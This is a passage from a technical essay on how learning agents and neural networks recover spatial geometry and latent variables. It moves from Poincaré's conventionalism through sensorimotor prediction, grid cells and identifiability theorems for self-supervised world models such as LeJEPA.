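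An object at a distance $u$ in front of a convex mirror of focal length $f$ appears at a distance $fu/(u+f)$ behind it. Its height shrinks by the factor $f/(u+f)$ and its depth by the square of that factor. With a focal length of one metre, a man nine metres away appears 90 centimetres behind the glass, a tenth as tall and a hundredth as deep, and the horizon appears within a metre of the glass. But if he measures a line with a ruler, the reflected ruler shrinks along with the reflected line, so the measurement in the mirror gives the same number of lengths. People living in the mirror could never discover by measuring that their bodies were not rigid. If they could talk to us, Helmholtz thought, neither side could convince the other that its own measurements were undistorted.

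Helmholtz's opponents, who followed Kant, believed that Euclid's axioms must hold in every experience of the external world. *Helmholtz's naturalized conception of geometry and his spatial theory of signs* describes how, in a later essay, he drew attention to the special role of the objects we measure with.

The people in the mirror still arrive at Euclid's geometry, because their counts agree with ours. Poincaré's own example gives a different result. His imaginary world lies inside a sphere of radius $R$, and its absolute temperature at a distance $r$ from the centre is proportional to $R^2-r^2$. All bodies expand with heat in the same proportion and take on the local temperature at once, so a ruler's length is proportional to $1-r^2/R^2$. Someone who measures outwards from the centre with a ruler that has unit length there will count

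$$\int_0^r\frac{dx}{1-x^2/R^2}=\frac{R}{2}\ln\frac{R+r}{R-r}$$

lengths. This number grows without limit as $r$ approaches $R$, so the inhabitants find that their world is infinite. If they measure a circle halfway out from the centre, its circumference comes to 3.81 times its diameter instead of 3.14 times. Poincaré also gave the sphere a refractive index that bends light along the paths that the rulers measure as shortest, so sighting along a ray agrees with the rulers. Because the inhabitants' own bodies shrink in the same way, their movements can undo displacements in this world, and the geometry they build is Lobachevski's non-Euclidean one.

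An outsider would say these people live in Euclidean space with an odd climate. Poincaré thought no experiment could settle the matter, because experiments test a geometry only together with a theory of rulers and light. If astronomers made an observation that conflicted with Euclid's geometry, they could always revise their optics instead. He compared asking whether Euclid's geometry is true to asking whether the metric system is true, and he expected people to keep Euclid's geometry for convenience.

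Albert Einstein replied to Poincaré in his 1921 lecture *Geometry and Experience*. He argued that geometry becomes a testable part of physics once we add the claim that practically rigid bodies fit together in the ways the geometry describes. He conceded that Poincaré was right in principle, since a complete physics would have to explain measuring rods instead of assuming them, but he thought physics was still far from that point. As evidence that measuring standards are reliable, he noted that atoms of the same element produce the same sharp spectral lines whatever their history, so standards that agree once apparently continue to agree.

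Hans Reichenbach's *The Philosophy of Space and Time* (1928) makes the conventional part more precise. A coordinative definition attaches a concept to a physical thing, as when people defined the metre by a particular bar. We also need such a definition for when rods in two different places have the same length, because comparing them requires an assumption about what happens to a rod when it is moved. We can correct for ordinary heat because it affects materials differently. A rise of 100 degrees lengthens a metre of steel by about 1.2 millimetres and a metre of aluminium by about 2.3. But the heat in Poincaré's sphere affects every material alike. Reichenbach called such influences universal forces and proposed setting them to zero by definition. Once we do so, the geometry is a matter of fact, and the inhabitants of the sphere are right to call their world non-Euclidean.

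Reichenbach's reply applies fairly directly to machines. An agent that learns space from its own movements has nothing else to measure distance with, so its body fixes the coordinative definition. Engineers who score its representation against external coordinates are using a different definition, so an agent in Poincaré's sphere would score badly without having made a mistake.

### Matching readings before and after a shift

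Sensor readings alone are a poor guide to position because they depend heavily on what is nearby. In one simulation in *Learning agent's spatial configuration from sensorimotor invariants*, a motor slides two light sensors along a line among five lamps. Rearranging the lamps completely changes the curve of readings for the same movement. When a second motor also moves the sensors along that line, many combinations of motor settings give the same reading, and the same combinations match however the lamps are arranged. Laflaquière and colleagues call each set of matching combinations a "point of view". For a simulated arm with a retina at its tip, the points of view formed a plane combined with a circle, which corresponds to the retina's position and orientation.

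From this, an agent can tell when it is back in the same place, but not how far apart two places are. *Learning abstract perceptual notions* (Terekhov and O'Regan, 2019) obtains distances by shifting the agent. The agent has two light sensors on a track and an internal signal $p$, between 0 and 1, that encodes the sensors' position with heavy distortion. It scans the scene and records both readings at every $p$. After an unexpected shift it scans again, and wherever both readings match an earlier pair to within 0.2 per cent, it links the old value $p$ to the new value $p'$. These links define a function $p'=\varphi(p)$. The same shift gives the same function whatever lamps are nearby, much as Poincaré said that one movement can undo the displacement of quite different objects.

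To find the distance between two values $p_1$ and $p_2$, the agent takes the function that carries $p_1$ to $p_2$ and finds the largest change it makes anywhere:

$$\mu(p_1,p_2)=\max_p|p-\varphi(p)|.$$

Since $\varphi$ depends only on the physical shift, equal distances have the same $\mu$ anywhere on the track. Doubling the distance may not exactly double $\mu$, but after 191 shifts the rescaled signal followed the true position closely. The functions had gaps near $p=0.3$ and $p=0.7$, where a large movement barely changes the signal. Terekhov and O'Regan fairly describe their algorithm as ad hoc, because they programmed the agent to look for exactly these matches.

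### A network that predicts its next view

Laflaquière and Garcia Ortiz (2019), in *Unsupervised Emergence of Egocentric Spatial Structure from Sensorimotor Prediction*, asked whether a network would find the same structure if its only task was to predict its next reading. Let $p$ now stand for the true position of the sensor relative to the agent's base and $\epsilon$ for the state of the surroundings, so that the reading is $s=g(p,\epsilon)$. The argument rests on the fact that shifting the surroundings one way has the same effect as shifting the sensor the other way:

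$$g(p,\epsilon+\delta)=g(p-\delta,\epsilon).$$

It also assumes that readings change smoothly with position and that no two positions give the same reading while the surroundings stay put.

Two conditions on the agent's experience follow. To learn topology, meaning which places are next to which, the agent needs steps during which the surroundings keep still. Similar readings before and after such a step then indicate nearby positions. To learn about distances, it also needs the surroundings to move rigidly between steps. Suppose the sensor gives readings $s_i$ and $s_j$ at positions $p_i$ and $p_j$. The surroundings shift by $\delta$, and the agent finds the same two readings at $p_i'$ and $p_j'$. Then $p_i'=p_i+\delta$ and $p_j'=p_j+\delta$, and subtracting gives

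$$p_j-p_i=p_j'-p_i'.$$

The two displacements are equal even if the motors moved quite differently to produce them. Moving the whole surroundings is equivalent to moving the agent's base, as an animal does when it walks.

The network has two parts, an encoder and a predictor. The encoder turns a motor setting into a short list of numbers $h$, usually three, and is applied to both the present motor setting and the next one. The predictor takes these two lists and the present sensor reading and outputs the next sensor reading. Training penalises only the squared error of this prediction, and no term rewards spatial structure.

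Laflaquière and Garcia Ortiz tried this in two simulated worlds. One is a grid of 10 by 10 squares whose edges wrap round. Its sensor gives four numbers, and one of its three motors does nothing. In the other, a three-segment arm moves a small colour camera (768 numbers per image) around a room with 16 objects. Each run used 150,000 steps, and there were 50 runs for each kind of exploration. The results in the grid world were:

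| When the surroundings moved | Prediction error | Which places are neighbours | Distances |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the middle of every step | High | Arbitrary | Wrong |
| Never | Low | Recovered | Partly right |
| Between steps | Low | Recovered | Recovered almost exactly |

The encoder also gave the same code to the five motor settings that put the sensor in the same square, so it had learned to ignore the idle motor. Codes with 25 numbers and bodies with six motors gave similar results. In the room, the predictor was too small to predict the images accurately, but the codes still represented distances well, so a good spatial code did not require accurate prediction.

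"Recovered" needs some qualification. Before scoring distances, Laflaquière and Garcia Ortiz fitted the best affine map, $\hat p=Ah+c$, from the codes to the true positions. They had to, because the evidence available to the agent cannot determine $A$. It consists only of statements that one displacement equals another. If $h=Mp+k$ for any invertible matrix $M$, then

$$h_j-h_i=M(p_j-p_i),$$

and equal displacements remain equal. Conversely, a continuous code that keeps all equal displacements equal must have this form. The matrix can stretch one direction or make the axes lean, so a square may come out as a parallelogram and a circle as an ellipse. The agent can learn that one place is twice as far east as another, but it cannot compare a metre east with a metre north. (Laflaquière and Garcia Ortiz write that affine maps preserve ratios of distances, which is true only for distances in parallel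 directions.)

An agent that could turn to cancel rotations of its surroundings could compare distances in different directions, because it would find that a metre east becomes a metre north after a quarter turn. Its representation of space would then be fixed except for a rotation or reflection and a choice of unit, which no agent can determine. The camera in these experiments always faced the same way, and Laflaquière and Garcia Ortiz name rotations as the obvious next step.

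### When the assumptions fail

The experiments shift whole rooms without changing their shape. If a room also stretched by 5 per cent, the readings would match a displacement of 20 centimetres with one of 21, and the agent would have evidence that the two are equal. If the stretching were random, no code could fit all the evidence, although the best compromise might still be close to regular. Stretching that follows a fixed law is worse in one respect, because the agent could learn a different geometry that predicts its readings accurately, as in Poincaré's sphere, and its prediction error would not reveal this.

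A more ordinary difficulty arises when a person walks across an otherwise still room, because no movement of the camera can restore the whole image. Poincaré suggested dividing bodies that change shape into small parts that each move almost like a solid. He thought that people learn to do this only after much experience with real solids, and the network has no way to treat parts of the image separately.

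In the room experiment, when the room never moved, the encoder sometimes gave similar codes to distant positions with similar views, which distorted the map. Moving the room between steps fixed this, because two positions that look alike with the room in one place usually look different with it in another. Moving the room would not help if wallpaper that repeats every 50 centimetres filled the whole view. Positions 50 centimetres apart would then give the same reading wherever the wall was, and an agent moving sideways would have good reason to conclude that it was moving around a ring.

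If the surroundings move at random in the middle of every step, the next reading is unpredictable and the network can do no better than output an average. The codes were then arbitrary in the grid world, but in the room they still showed roughly which places were neighbours. When the arm is stretched out to the right, its sensor never sees what is on the far left, so each motor setting has its own mixture of views, and neighbouring settings have similar mixtures. Smaller movements of the surroundings should distort the codes less. A steady drift adds the same offset to every step, which the predictor can learn, while random drifts of a few centimetres should mostly blur distances of about that size.

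### How much the designer supplies

The architecture alone cannot explain the regular distances, because the network and the training objective were the same in all three kinds of exploration and only the timing of the surroundings' movements differed. This partly answers the objection that the designers of these agents put the spatial structure there themselves. Laflaquière and colleagues make a similar complaint about robotics in general, where engineers choose a robot's building blocks and preprocess its data according to their own intuitions about perception.

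But the data and the objective don't fully explain them either. If we distort the trained network's code with any smooth invertible function and have the predictor first undo the distortion, the predictions and the training error stay the same, but the distances between codes become irregular. The network must therefore learn the regular code partly because of its inductive bias, a learner's tendency to arrive at some solutions rather than others that fit the data equally well. Presumably it is easier for a small predictor to apply one rule from every starting point, which it can do if equal displacements have equal codes. This would not have worried Poincaré, who allowed the mind some structure of its own, but it means the experiment shows less than its title suggests.

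### Grid-like units in trained networks

Neuroscientists have argued longer about designers' choices. A place cell is a neuron in the hippocampus that fires when an animal is in a particular spot. A grid cell, in the nearby entorhinal cortex, fires at many spots that form a hexagonal lattice. In 2018 two groups reported grid-like units in networks trained to navigate, which seemed to suggest that any good navigator would develop them. *If Grid Cells Are the Answer, What Is the Question?* (Dorrell and Whittington, 2026) reviews what has happened since. Some of the early lattices were square, and critics have compared others to smoothed noise.

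The fiercest dispute concerns networks that learn to output the activity of simulated place cells. The designers often gave each of these cells a difference-of-Gaussians profile, a narrow bump minus a wider one, which leaves a dip all the way around the peak. For bumps of equal volume with widths $\sigma_1<\sigma_2$, the strength of a wave with wavenumber $k$ in such a profile is

$$e^{-\sigma_1^2k^2/2}-e^{-\sigma_2^2k^2/2}.$$

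This is zero at $k=0$ and largest where

$$k^2=\frac{2\ln(\sigma_2^2/\sigma_1^2)}{\sigma_2^2-\sigma_1^2}.$$

Widths of 12 and 24 centimetres, for example, favour waves about 78 centimetres long. If activity cannot be negative, the best combination is three such waves at 60 degrees to one another, which add up to a hexagonal lattice with 91 centimetres between neighbouring peaks. The lattice spacing in these models therefore follows from the two widths that the designer chose. An ordinary Gaussian bump favours only an infinitely long wave.

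Critics also showed that the parameters need careful tuning. Dorrell and Whittington do not consider this fatal, since a brain could have the right parameters. They are more concerned that real place cells fit a plain Gaussian better than the profile with a dip. Without a navigation task, these models also produce lattices at two orientations 30 degrees apart, whereas neighbouring grid cells in a brain share one orientation and differ only by a sideways shift.

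Their own explanation relies on path integration, which means keeping track of one's position by adding up one's movements. If all the cells in a group, or module, have the same lattice shifted by different amounts, then the active cell and the next step together determine which cell should fire next, wherever the animal is. A code with this property must satisfy

$$g(x+\Delta x)=W(\Delta x)\,g(x)$$

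at every position $x$, where $g(x)$ is the activity at $x$ and the matrix $W$ depends only on the step. This is close to Poincaré's idea that a displacement is the same displacement wherever it begins. Dorrell and Whittington calculated which codes are best when neurons are scarce and activity cannot be negative. The answer depends on whether the objective rewards positions that a simple weighted sum can distinguish, or also those that need a nonlinear readout:

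| Objective | Without path integration | With path integration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Place cells with one field each | One module of grid cells |
| Nonlinear | Place cells with several scattered fields | Several modules of grid cells |

When there are more neurons than positions, all four cases give ordinary place cells. Grid cells are therefore the best code only under fairly specific demands, and finding them in a network is weak evidence that it has learned space in general. A network that has grid-like units may not even use them. Two groups found that standard recurrent networks did path integration with units that fire in stripes, and could do it without the grid-like ones. In mice, however, a genetic change that disrupted grid cells but left other spatial cells intact made path integration worse.

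Wang, Morris and colleagues (2026), in *A simple model of co-emergence of grid and place fields*, removed the simulated place cells from the training target. Their recurrent network has 2,048 units and predicts the next sensory reading from incomplete earlier ones and from its own turning and speed. In the main run it developed 58 grid-like and 307 place-like units. Across ten random seeds, the number of place-like units varied little (299.4 ± 4.9), but the number of grid-like units varied much more (30.0 ± 19.2). Relaxing the threshold for a grid-like pattern from 0.3 to 0.1 raised the main run's count from 58 to 542. The finding that grid-like units appear across much of a sweep of 1,000 training configurations uses the looser threshold.

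In this model too, the grid-like units depend on design choices. Every unit must be either purely excitatory or purely inhibitory, as most neurons are, and dropping this rule reduced the number of grid-like units from 58 to 3. Giving units a learnable offset eliminated the grid-like ones entirely. The place-like units remained after that change, so they seem to depend much less on such choices.

Grid-like units also appeared when the network received no information about its own movements. But the simulated arena never moves, so apart from noise and missing inputs, every change in the sensor readings comes from the agent's own motion. The network therefore never has to separate changes of place from changes of state, which was the problem Poincaré set out to solve. This makes the result weak evidence against his view that a being which could not feel itself move would never form a concept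 of space.

The arena supplies distances as well. Wang and colleagues generate 1,024 sensory channels by smoothing random patterns over widths of 6 to 12 centimetres, equally everywhere apart from the walls. For a pattern smoothed over a width $\sigma$, the average squared difference between the readings at two places a distance $D$ apart is proportional to

$$1-e^{-D^2/4\sigma^2}.$$

With so many channels, the difference between two readings gives a good estimate of $D$ for places up to about 40 centimetres apart, without any movement. This isn't possible in Laflaquière and Garcia Ortiz's grid world, which has only four channels. Smoothing the sensory patterns more in one half of the arena than in the other would help show how much the co-emergence model depends on them. If the lattice spacing changed at the boundary, the network's unit of length would come from the sensory patterns.

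## When observations fix the underlying variables

Laflaquière and Garcia Ortiz's agent could learn positions only up to an affine map, because its evidence fitted every stretched or slanted version of them equally well. That is a result about identifiability. Latent variables are identifiable when the data and some stated assumptions fix them up to a named ambiguity. Let $z$ stand for the latent variables, $g$ for the unknown process that turns them into an observation $x=g(z)$, and $f$ for the trained encoder. The combined map $h(z)=f(g(z))$ then takes the true variables to the learned ones. To prove identifiability, one shows that every $h$ that reaches the optimum of the training objective belongs to a small family. The smaller the family, the more a user can do with the representation:

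| Learned variables match the true ones up to | What a user can rely on | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Any smooth invertible remapping | Which states are the same and which are close neighbours | Distances, straight lines, single variables |
| A linear map | Straight lines, equal displacements, linear probes | Comparing distances in different directions |
| A rotation or reflection | All distances and angles, in standardised units | Which direction belongs to which variable |
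| Order and sign | Each variable by itself | Names, and which way is positive |

A proof that observations fix the underlying variables needs no labels, so it seems well suited to a lava lamp or a flame, for which nobody has reference values.

### Why unlabelled pictures are not enough

Take two independent variables, each with a standard Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026), in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, use a map that turns each point about the origin by an angle proportional to its distance from it:

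$$g(z)=R(\pi\lVert z\rVert)\,z,$$

where $R(\alpha)$ is a rotation by $\alpha$. The point $(0.5,0)$ moves to $(0,0.5)$, the point $(1,0)$ moves to $(-1,0)$, and $(2,0)$ stays where it is. The two variables are now thoroughly scrambled. But the density of the original pair depends only on the distance from the origin, and the map merely turns each circle within itself, so the scrambled pair also consists of two independent standard Gaussians. Someone who has only a pile of observations can't tell which pair came first, and a larger pile doesn't help.

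The same construction works for any two independent continuous variables. One can remap them to Gaussians, apply the spiral and undo the remapping, which gives another independent pair with the original distributions.

Statisticians call this problem nonlinear independent component analysis. In the linear version, each sensor records a weighted sum of independent sources, and one can separate the sources as long as they are not Gaussian. Aapo Hyvärinen and Petteri Pajunen studied the nonlinear version in 1999, and Francesco Locatello and colleagues studied it for deep learning in 2019. *On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models* (Zhang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) summarises both studies as showing that nonlinear observations do not generally identify the latent variables without further assumptions or an extra signal.

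Time can provide such a signal. Suppose the true state moves from $(2,0)$ to $(2.1,0)$. The spiral turns the second point 18 degrees further than the first, so a step of 0.1 becomes one of 0.65. If we can assume the true variables change smoothly from frame to frame, this larger step counts against the scrambled pair.

### Sun-centred angles from an Earth-centred sky

*Discovering Physical Concepts with Neural Networks* (Iten, Metger and colleagues, 2020) was an early attempt to find physical variables this way. Its network, SciNet, compresses observations into a few numbers, which a second network uses to answer questions about the system. In one experiment, SciNet received 3,665 simulated weekly observations of the directions of the Sun and Mars as seen from Earth, and had to predict these directions in later weeks. It stored linear combinations of the angles of Earth and Mars as seen from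 the Sun.

Iten and colleagues made three assumptions that largely determined what the network learned: it had two internal numbers, these could change only by adding a constant at each step, and the simulated orbits were circular. On circular orbits, Earth moves 6.9 degrees around the Sun each week and Mars moves 3.7, so their angles around the Sun, and any linear combination of them, change by a constant amount. The direction of Mars from Earth changes unevenly, since Mars sometimes appears to move backwards. The constraint on the update therefore selects the Sun-centred angles, but it cannot distinguish them from their linear combinations.

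One of the two angles was also already in the observations, because the direction from the Sun to Earth is the direction from Earth to the Sun plus 180 degrees. Mars's real orbit is an ellipse, so its Sun-centred angle runs up to about 11 degrees ahead of or behind steady motion. A network that can only add a constant would have to store a fictitious angle that advances steadily instead of the real one.

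SciNet's variables fit Sun-centred and Earth-centred models equally well, so Iten and colleagues overstate the result when they compare it to Copernicus's conclusion that the planets go round the Sun. In a simple Earth-centred model, Mars moves on a small circle whose centre moves round the Earth on a larger one, and the two angles that describe this motion are the same two that SciNet found.

In another experiment, SciNet stored a pendulum's frequency and damping in separate numbers. This experiment assumed that the two vary independently in the training data. Iten and colleagues say that their results depend on such uncorrelated sampling, and that correlated parameters would need a further criterion.

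### The LeJEPA theorem

A joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) learns by matching the representations of related inputs, such as two nearby frames, without reconstructing pixels. LeJEPA is a version that Randall Balestriero and Yann LeCun introduced in 2025. Klindt and colleagues proved that it recovers the latent variables up to a rotation or reflection, given the right sort of world. They assume:

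1. The latent variables are independent of one another and change independently.
2. Their distribution is the same in both views.
3. The next value of each variable is some function of its present value, plus noise that doesn't depend on that value.

For the main theorem they also assume that the variables are standard Gaussians that change according to

$$z'=\rho z+\sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\eta,$$

where $\eta$ is fresh Gaussian noise and $\rho$, between 0 and 1, is the correlation between the views. The observation also has to preserve the latent variables. A single frame of our pendulum contains nothing about its velocity, and no theorem can put it back.

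The learner minimises the average squared distance between the two representations, $\lVert h(z')-h(z)\rVert^2$, while requiring $h(z)$ to have a standard Gaussian distribution. This requirement, like the wrong futures in Martini and colleagues' batches, rules out an encoder that ignores its input. LeJEPA enforces it only approximately, with a penalty. Since each output has a variance of one, its average squared change between the views is 2 minus twice its correlation between them, so minimising the distance means finding the outputs with the highest correlation.

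The proof splits every possible output into a linear part, a quadratic part, a cubic part and so on, using the Hermite polynomials $z$, $z^2-1$, $z^3-3z$ and their successors. These are uncorrelated with one another when $z$ is Gaussian. For the quadratic one, averaging over the noise gives

$$E[z'^2-1\mid z]=\rho^2z^2+(1-\rho^2)-1=\rho^2(z^2-1).$$

A feature of degree $k$ has a correlation of $\rho^k$ between views. With $\rho=0.9$, the correlation is 0.9 for a linear feature, 0.81 for a quadratic one and 0.73 for a cubic one. Products of different variables, such as $z_1z_2$, also count as quadratic. Parts of different degree are uncorrelated across the views, so a combination of them cannot have a higher correlation than its most correlated part. For example, an output with 80 per cent of its variance in the linear part and 20 per cent in the quadratic part has a correlation of $0.8\times0.9+0.2\times0.81=0.882$.

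Any nonlinearity therefore lowers the correlation, so the best outputs are all linear. Because they must also be uncorrelated with unit variance, the linear map has to be a rotation or reflection $Q$. For $N$ variables the loss is at least $2(1-\rho)N$, and it reaches that value only when $h(z)=Qz$. Klindt and colleagues checked their proofs in the proof assistant Lean, taking some standard background results as given. It is still unknown how closely any real system matches the theorem's assumptions.

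### Why the variables have to be Gaussian

The second theorem is a converse: within the class of worlds that the three assumptions describe, only Gaussian variables give this guarantee. Treat the changes as continuous in time, with noise of constant strength $K$. If $z$ itself is to be the feature that changes most slowly, its probability density $p$ must satisfy

$$K\,\frac{d}{dz}\log p(z)=-\lambda z$$

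for some positive constant $\lambda$. Integrating makes $\log p$ a downward parabola, and that is a Gaussian. For other distributions the slowest feature still rises steadily with $z$, but it bends, so one recovers the order of the values and not their spacing.

A Gaussian distribution is not quite sufficient, though, according to an appendix to the paper. Suppose each value between $-1$ and 1 changes sign before the usual step. The variable keeps its Gaussian distribution and all three assumptions hold. But with $\rho=0.9$, its correlation between views falls to 0.54, while the correlation of its square, which the sign change doesn't affect, stays at 0.81. The learner would do better by storing the variable's size and dropping its sign.

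Variables that change at different speeds cause a similar problem. Suppose the lighting in a scene has a correlation of 0.99 between frames and the position of a ball has a correlation of 0.9. The square of the lighting has a correlation of about 0.98, which is still higher than the ball's. If the objective requires only that the outputs be uncorrelated, a two-number representation will encode the lighting and its square and leave out the ball. Klindt and colleagues saw this kind of substitution when they gave simulated variables different speeds. The frozen noise in Gulati and Nemenman's pendulum clips is an extreme case of a slow variable that displaces the physical variables from the representation.

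The converse applies to LeJEPA's objective, which compares the two views directly. *Understanding Self-Supervised Learning via Latent Distribution Matching* (Mikulasch and Zenke, 2026) proved that a model with a learned predictor can recover the variables up to an affine map, whatever their distribution, provided that the errors of the best prediction are Gaussian with the same spread everywhere. This uniform noise rules out maps that bend the space. The possible next states form a cloud of the same size and shape around every predicted state, and a bent map would distort some clouds more than others. In a simulated test with nonlinear motion and a swirl applied to the pictures, a linear fit from the learned variables explained 94 per cent of the variance in the true position. The theorem still needs an encoder that loses no information, and it assumes that the noise is Gaussian instead of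 the variables.

### How wrong the answer can be

No real training run reaches the optimum exactly, so Klindt and colleagues also bound the error. Let $\delta$ be the excess of the matching loss over its ideal value and $\varepsilon$ the departure of the outputs from unit variance and zero correlation. Then for some rotation or reflection $Q$,

$$E\lVert h(z)-Qz\rVert^2\le D+(\varepsilon+D)^2,\qquad D=\frac{\delta}{2\rho(1-\rho)}.$$

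With two variables, $\rho=0.9$, $\delta=0.018$ and $\varepsilon=0.05$, the bound is 0.12, or about 6 per cent of the total variance.

Klindt and colleagues' bound covers a learner that falls somewhat short in an exactly Gaussian world. It has no term for how far the world is from Gaussian, so it doesn't support their claim that the guarantee degrades gracefully when their assumptions don't hold exactly in practice. Only their experiments address worlds that aren't exactly Gaussian.

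In simulations that satisfy the assumptions, LeJEPA recovered up to 2,048 latent variables almost perfectly ($R^2$ above 0.999). Recovery was best for Gaussian variables, as the converse predicts, but LeJEPA also worked for a fairly wide range of other distribution shapes. When the encoder had fewer outputs than there were latent variables, it kept as many independent directions as it had outputs and lost the rest.

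The most informative test uses Reacher, a simulated arm with two joints. When the team drew joint angles from the Gaussian process and rendered images of the arm, a linear fit recovered the angles with an $R^2$ of 0.95. They then rendered images the same way using joint angles from recordings of a trained controller moving the arm towards targets. With frames one step apart, the fit recovered the shoulder angle with an $R^2$ of 0.71 and the wrist angle not at all. With frames eight steps apart, the $R^2$ was 0.80 for the shoulder and 0.78 for the wrist. The arm and the renderer were the same, so the drop in accuracy came from how the arm had moved. The controller put the wrist in two positions more often than others and moved the joints at different speeds, among other departures from the assumptions, and the experiment doesn't separate their effects.

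On real photographs, linear probes for nine human-annotated features averaged 67.7 per cent accuracy with LeJEPA, compared with 58.9 for DINO, another self-supervised method trained on the same images, and 55.5 for raw pixels. These results support the theorem only weakly, because nobody knows whether the annotated features are among the latent variables it concerns.

### From a rotation to single variables

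An unknown rotation is harmless for some purposes. Klindt and colleagues prove that a planner whose objective depends only on distances, such as the distance to a goal, will choose the same actions in the rotated variables as in the true ones. *DSReg* (Zheng, Klindt and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where the rotation does matter, in which a household robot has to slide a cup to the left without moving a nearby knife. If one learned number mixes the positions of the cup and the knife, changing that number moves both.

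Studying the distribution cannot undo the mixing, because a round Gaussian cloud looks the same after any rotation. Zheng and colleagues look at which parts of the observation each variable affects. Suppose the cup affects three pixels and the knife affects five others, for a total of eight dependencies. After a 45-degree rotation, each learned variable affects all eight pixels, so there are sixteen. DSReg therefore searches for the rotation with the fewest dependencies. It estimates the dependencies from how the pixels vary with the representation around sample points.

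Zheng and colleagues prove that the sparsest rotation recovers every variable up to order and sign if no two variables have the same footprint and the dependencies don't happen to cancel. Footprints may overlap, and one may contain another. For example, a lamp that affects all eight pixels and a cup that affects three of them make eleven dependencies, still fewer than sixteen. In tests with encoders trained on rendered pictures, the method did as well as a rotation fitted to the true labels. The team has not yet tried it on a physical robot.

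Position is an awkward case. If a ball can move anywhere in the picture, its horizontal and vertical positions each affect every pixel it can reach, so their footprints are identical. One could first add up the pixels in each row and each column, and Zheng and colleagues allow fixed preprocessing of this kind, but then the engineer has supplied the two axes. This may be no great loss, since no pair of axes is the true one for a ball on a table.

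### Actions have to vary

These results don't cover what happens when a robot acts. Zhang and colleagues study worlds in which the next state $z'$ is $Az+Ba$ plus Gaussian noise, where $z$ is the current state, $a$ is the action, and $A$ and $B$ are fixed matrices. Suppose the state is a single variable, with $A=0.5$ and $B=1$, and the robot always chose $a=0.3z$ while the data were collected. Every recorded transition then follows $z'=0.8z$ plus noise. The transitions would follow the same equation if $A=0.8$ and $B=0$, so that the action had no effect, or if $A=0.2$ and $B=2$, so that it had twice the effect. A model can therefore predict the recorded transitions as accurately as the noise allows and still be wrong about what would happen if the robot acted differently.

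The remedy is to vary the actions taken from the same state. Zhang and colleagues prove that if the actions vary in every direction, and the true variables are sufficiently more predictable than any nonlinear feature, the optimum recovers both the state and the effect of actions, up to one shared rotation or reflection. Even a little variation is enough in principle, but in practice it can leave the model inaccurate on new actions. If the random part of each action has standard deviation $\sigma$, a model with a small excess error $\delta$ on the recorded behaviour can have an error of $\delta/\sigma^2$ on freely varied actions, which is $100\delta$ when $\sigma=0.1$. In their simulations, models trained without this variation predicted well on the recorded behaviour but badly on other actions, and planning improved sharply as the variation increased.

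Skilled behaviour is thus poor training data both because it concentrates the states in a narrow range, as with Reacher's wrist, and because it makes the actions depend on the states.

### A gripper's missing angle

A robot can also use its own sensor readings as labels instead of relying on the theorem. In *Is Forward Prediction Enough?*, Yan, Zhu and colleagues (2026) examined LeWorldModel, which adds actions to the LeJEPA recipe, on a simulated arm that handles cubes. They froze the encoder and fitted linear and nonlinear probes. The probes could barely recover the gripper's yaw, its rotation about the vertical axis. The correlation between their output and the true angle was at most 0.11, which corresponds to about 1 per cent of the variance. Training the model to also predict the robot's actions did not help. DINOv2, a general-purpose image encoder trained on far more images, reached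 a correlation of 0.50.

Yan and colleagues then added two training tasks. One small network had to output the robot's joint angles, gripper state and gripper pose from each representation, and another had to output the change in joint angles from each pair of representations. They discarded both networks after training. The yaw probe now reached 0.98, and the robot also planned better.

They call the original failure an "identifiability gap", but they use "identifiability" to mean what a probe can read from one trained network, which is different from showing that an objective fixes a variable. The failure doesn't contradict Klindt and colleagues' theorem, because this robot hardly meets its assumptions. Presumably the encoder could predict its own future well enough without the yaw. The figure of 0.98 doesn't show that the encoder discovered yaw from unlabelled video, since the training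 signal included the gripper's pose, but it does show that the pictures contained the angle all along.

### What a theorem about an idealised world justifies

On one view, the theorem justifies quite a lot. Before these results, a high probe score described only one network and one set of labels. The theorem explains why such scores should occur and when they should not, and some of its less obvious predictions were correct, including the peak at Gaussian distributions and the slow variable that displaces a fast one. Klindt and colleagues add that useful latent variables are often sums of many small influences, and such sums tend to be Gaussian.

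The other answer is that it justifies nothing about a particular real system until someone shows that the system is close enough to the ideal one. Nobody has an error formula like the pendulum's $a^2/16$ for variables that are somewhat dependent or somewhat non-Gaussian. The assumptions are also about variables that nobody can observe, and Klindt and colleagues concede that observations alone can't establish whether these latent variables are Gaussian.

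Part of the theorem's result is true by definition. A speck of dust in a dish of water that is warmer on the left takes larger random steps there. A model that assumes equal noise everywhere will recover a coordinate in which all the steps are equally large, and that coordinate is squeezed on the left compared with a ruler in metres. The model's predictions may be excellent, but the choice of what counts as an equal step determines the geometry, as in Poincaré's heated sphere. An engineer who needs metres has to get them from another source.

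The second answer seems right to me for claims about a given system, as the frictionless pendulum shows. If the encoder receives two frames, velocity is available to it. As the rod swings, its angle and velocity change while its energy stays constant. Energy therefore has a correlation of 1 between views, and the matching part of LeJEPA's objective ranks it above angle and velocity, the two variables needed to say where the rod is. Adding a flexible predictor removes this preference, but the motion has no noise to set a scale for distances, so any smooth remapping of angle and velocity predicts equally well. Martini and colleagues found this ambiguity in their own pendulum model.

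## Which experiments can tell rival explanations apart

A protractor fixed behind the rod of Martini and colleagues' pendulum would show which remapping of angle and velocity is the right one. More film would not, however much was collected, because it only repeats the same kind of evidence. So before collecting more data, it is worth asking whether any available experiment would give different results under the remaining explanations.

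### Two laws with the same orbit

Yuan and Liu (2026), in *When Can World Models Recover Physical Laws?*, work through an example with two laws of attraction towards a fixed centre. In one, the pull falls with the square of the distance $r$, as gravity does. In the other, it grows in proportion to the distance, as the pull of a spring does. In units where both laws give an acceleration of 1 at radius 1,

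$$a_{\text{gravity}}=\frac{1}{r^2},\qquad a_{\text{spring}}=r.$$

An object moving in a circle at speed $v$ accelerates towards the centre at $v^2/r$. At radius 1 and speed 1 this acceleration is 1, which matches both laws. The object therefore follows the same circular orbit, with the same position at every moment, under either law. Even if a model could predict an endless, perfect recording of this orbit without error, nobody could tell from the recording which law it had learned.

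If the object is now released from rest at radius 2, its acceleration is 1/4 under the gravity-like law and 2 under the spring-like one. Its radius at time $t$ is $2\cos t$ under the spring-like law and, to good accuracy at short times, $2-t^2/8-t^4/384$ under the gravity-like law. At $t=0.4$ the radii are 1.842 and 1.980, a gap of 0.138.

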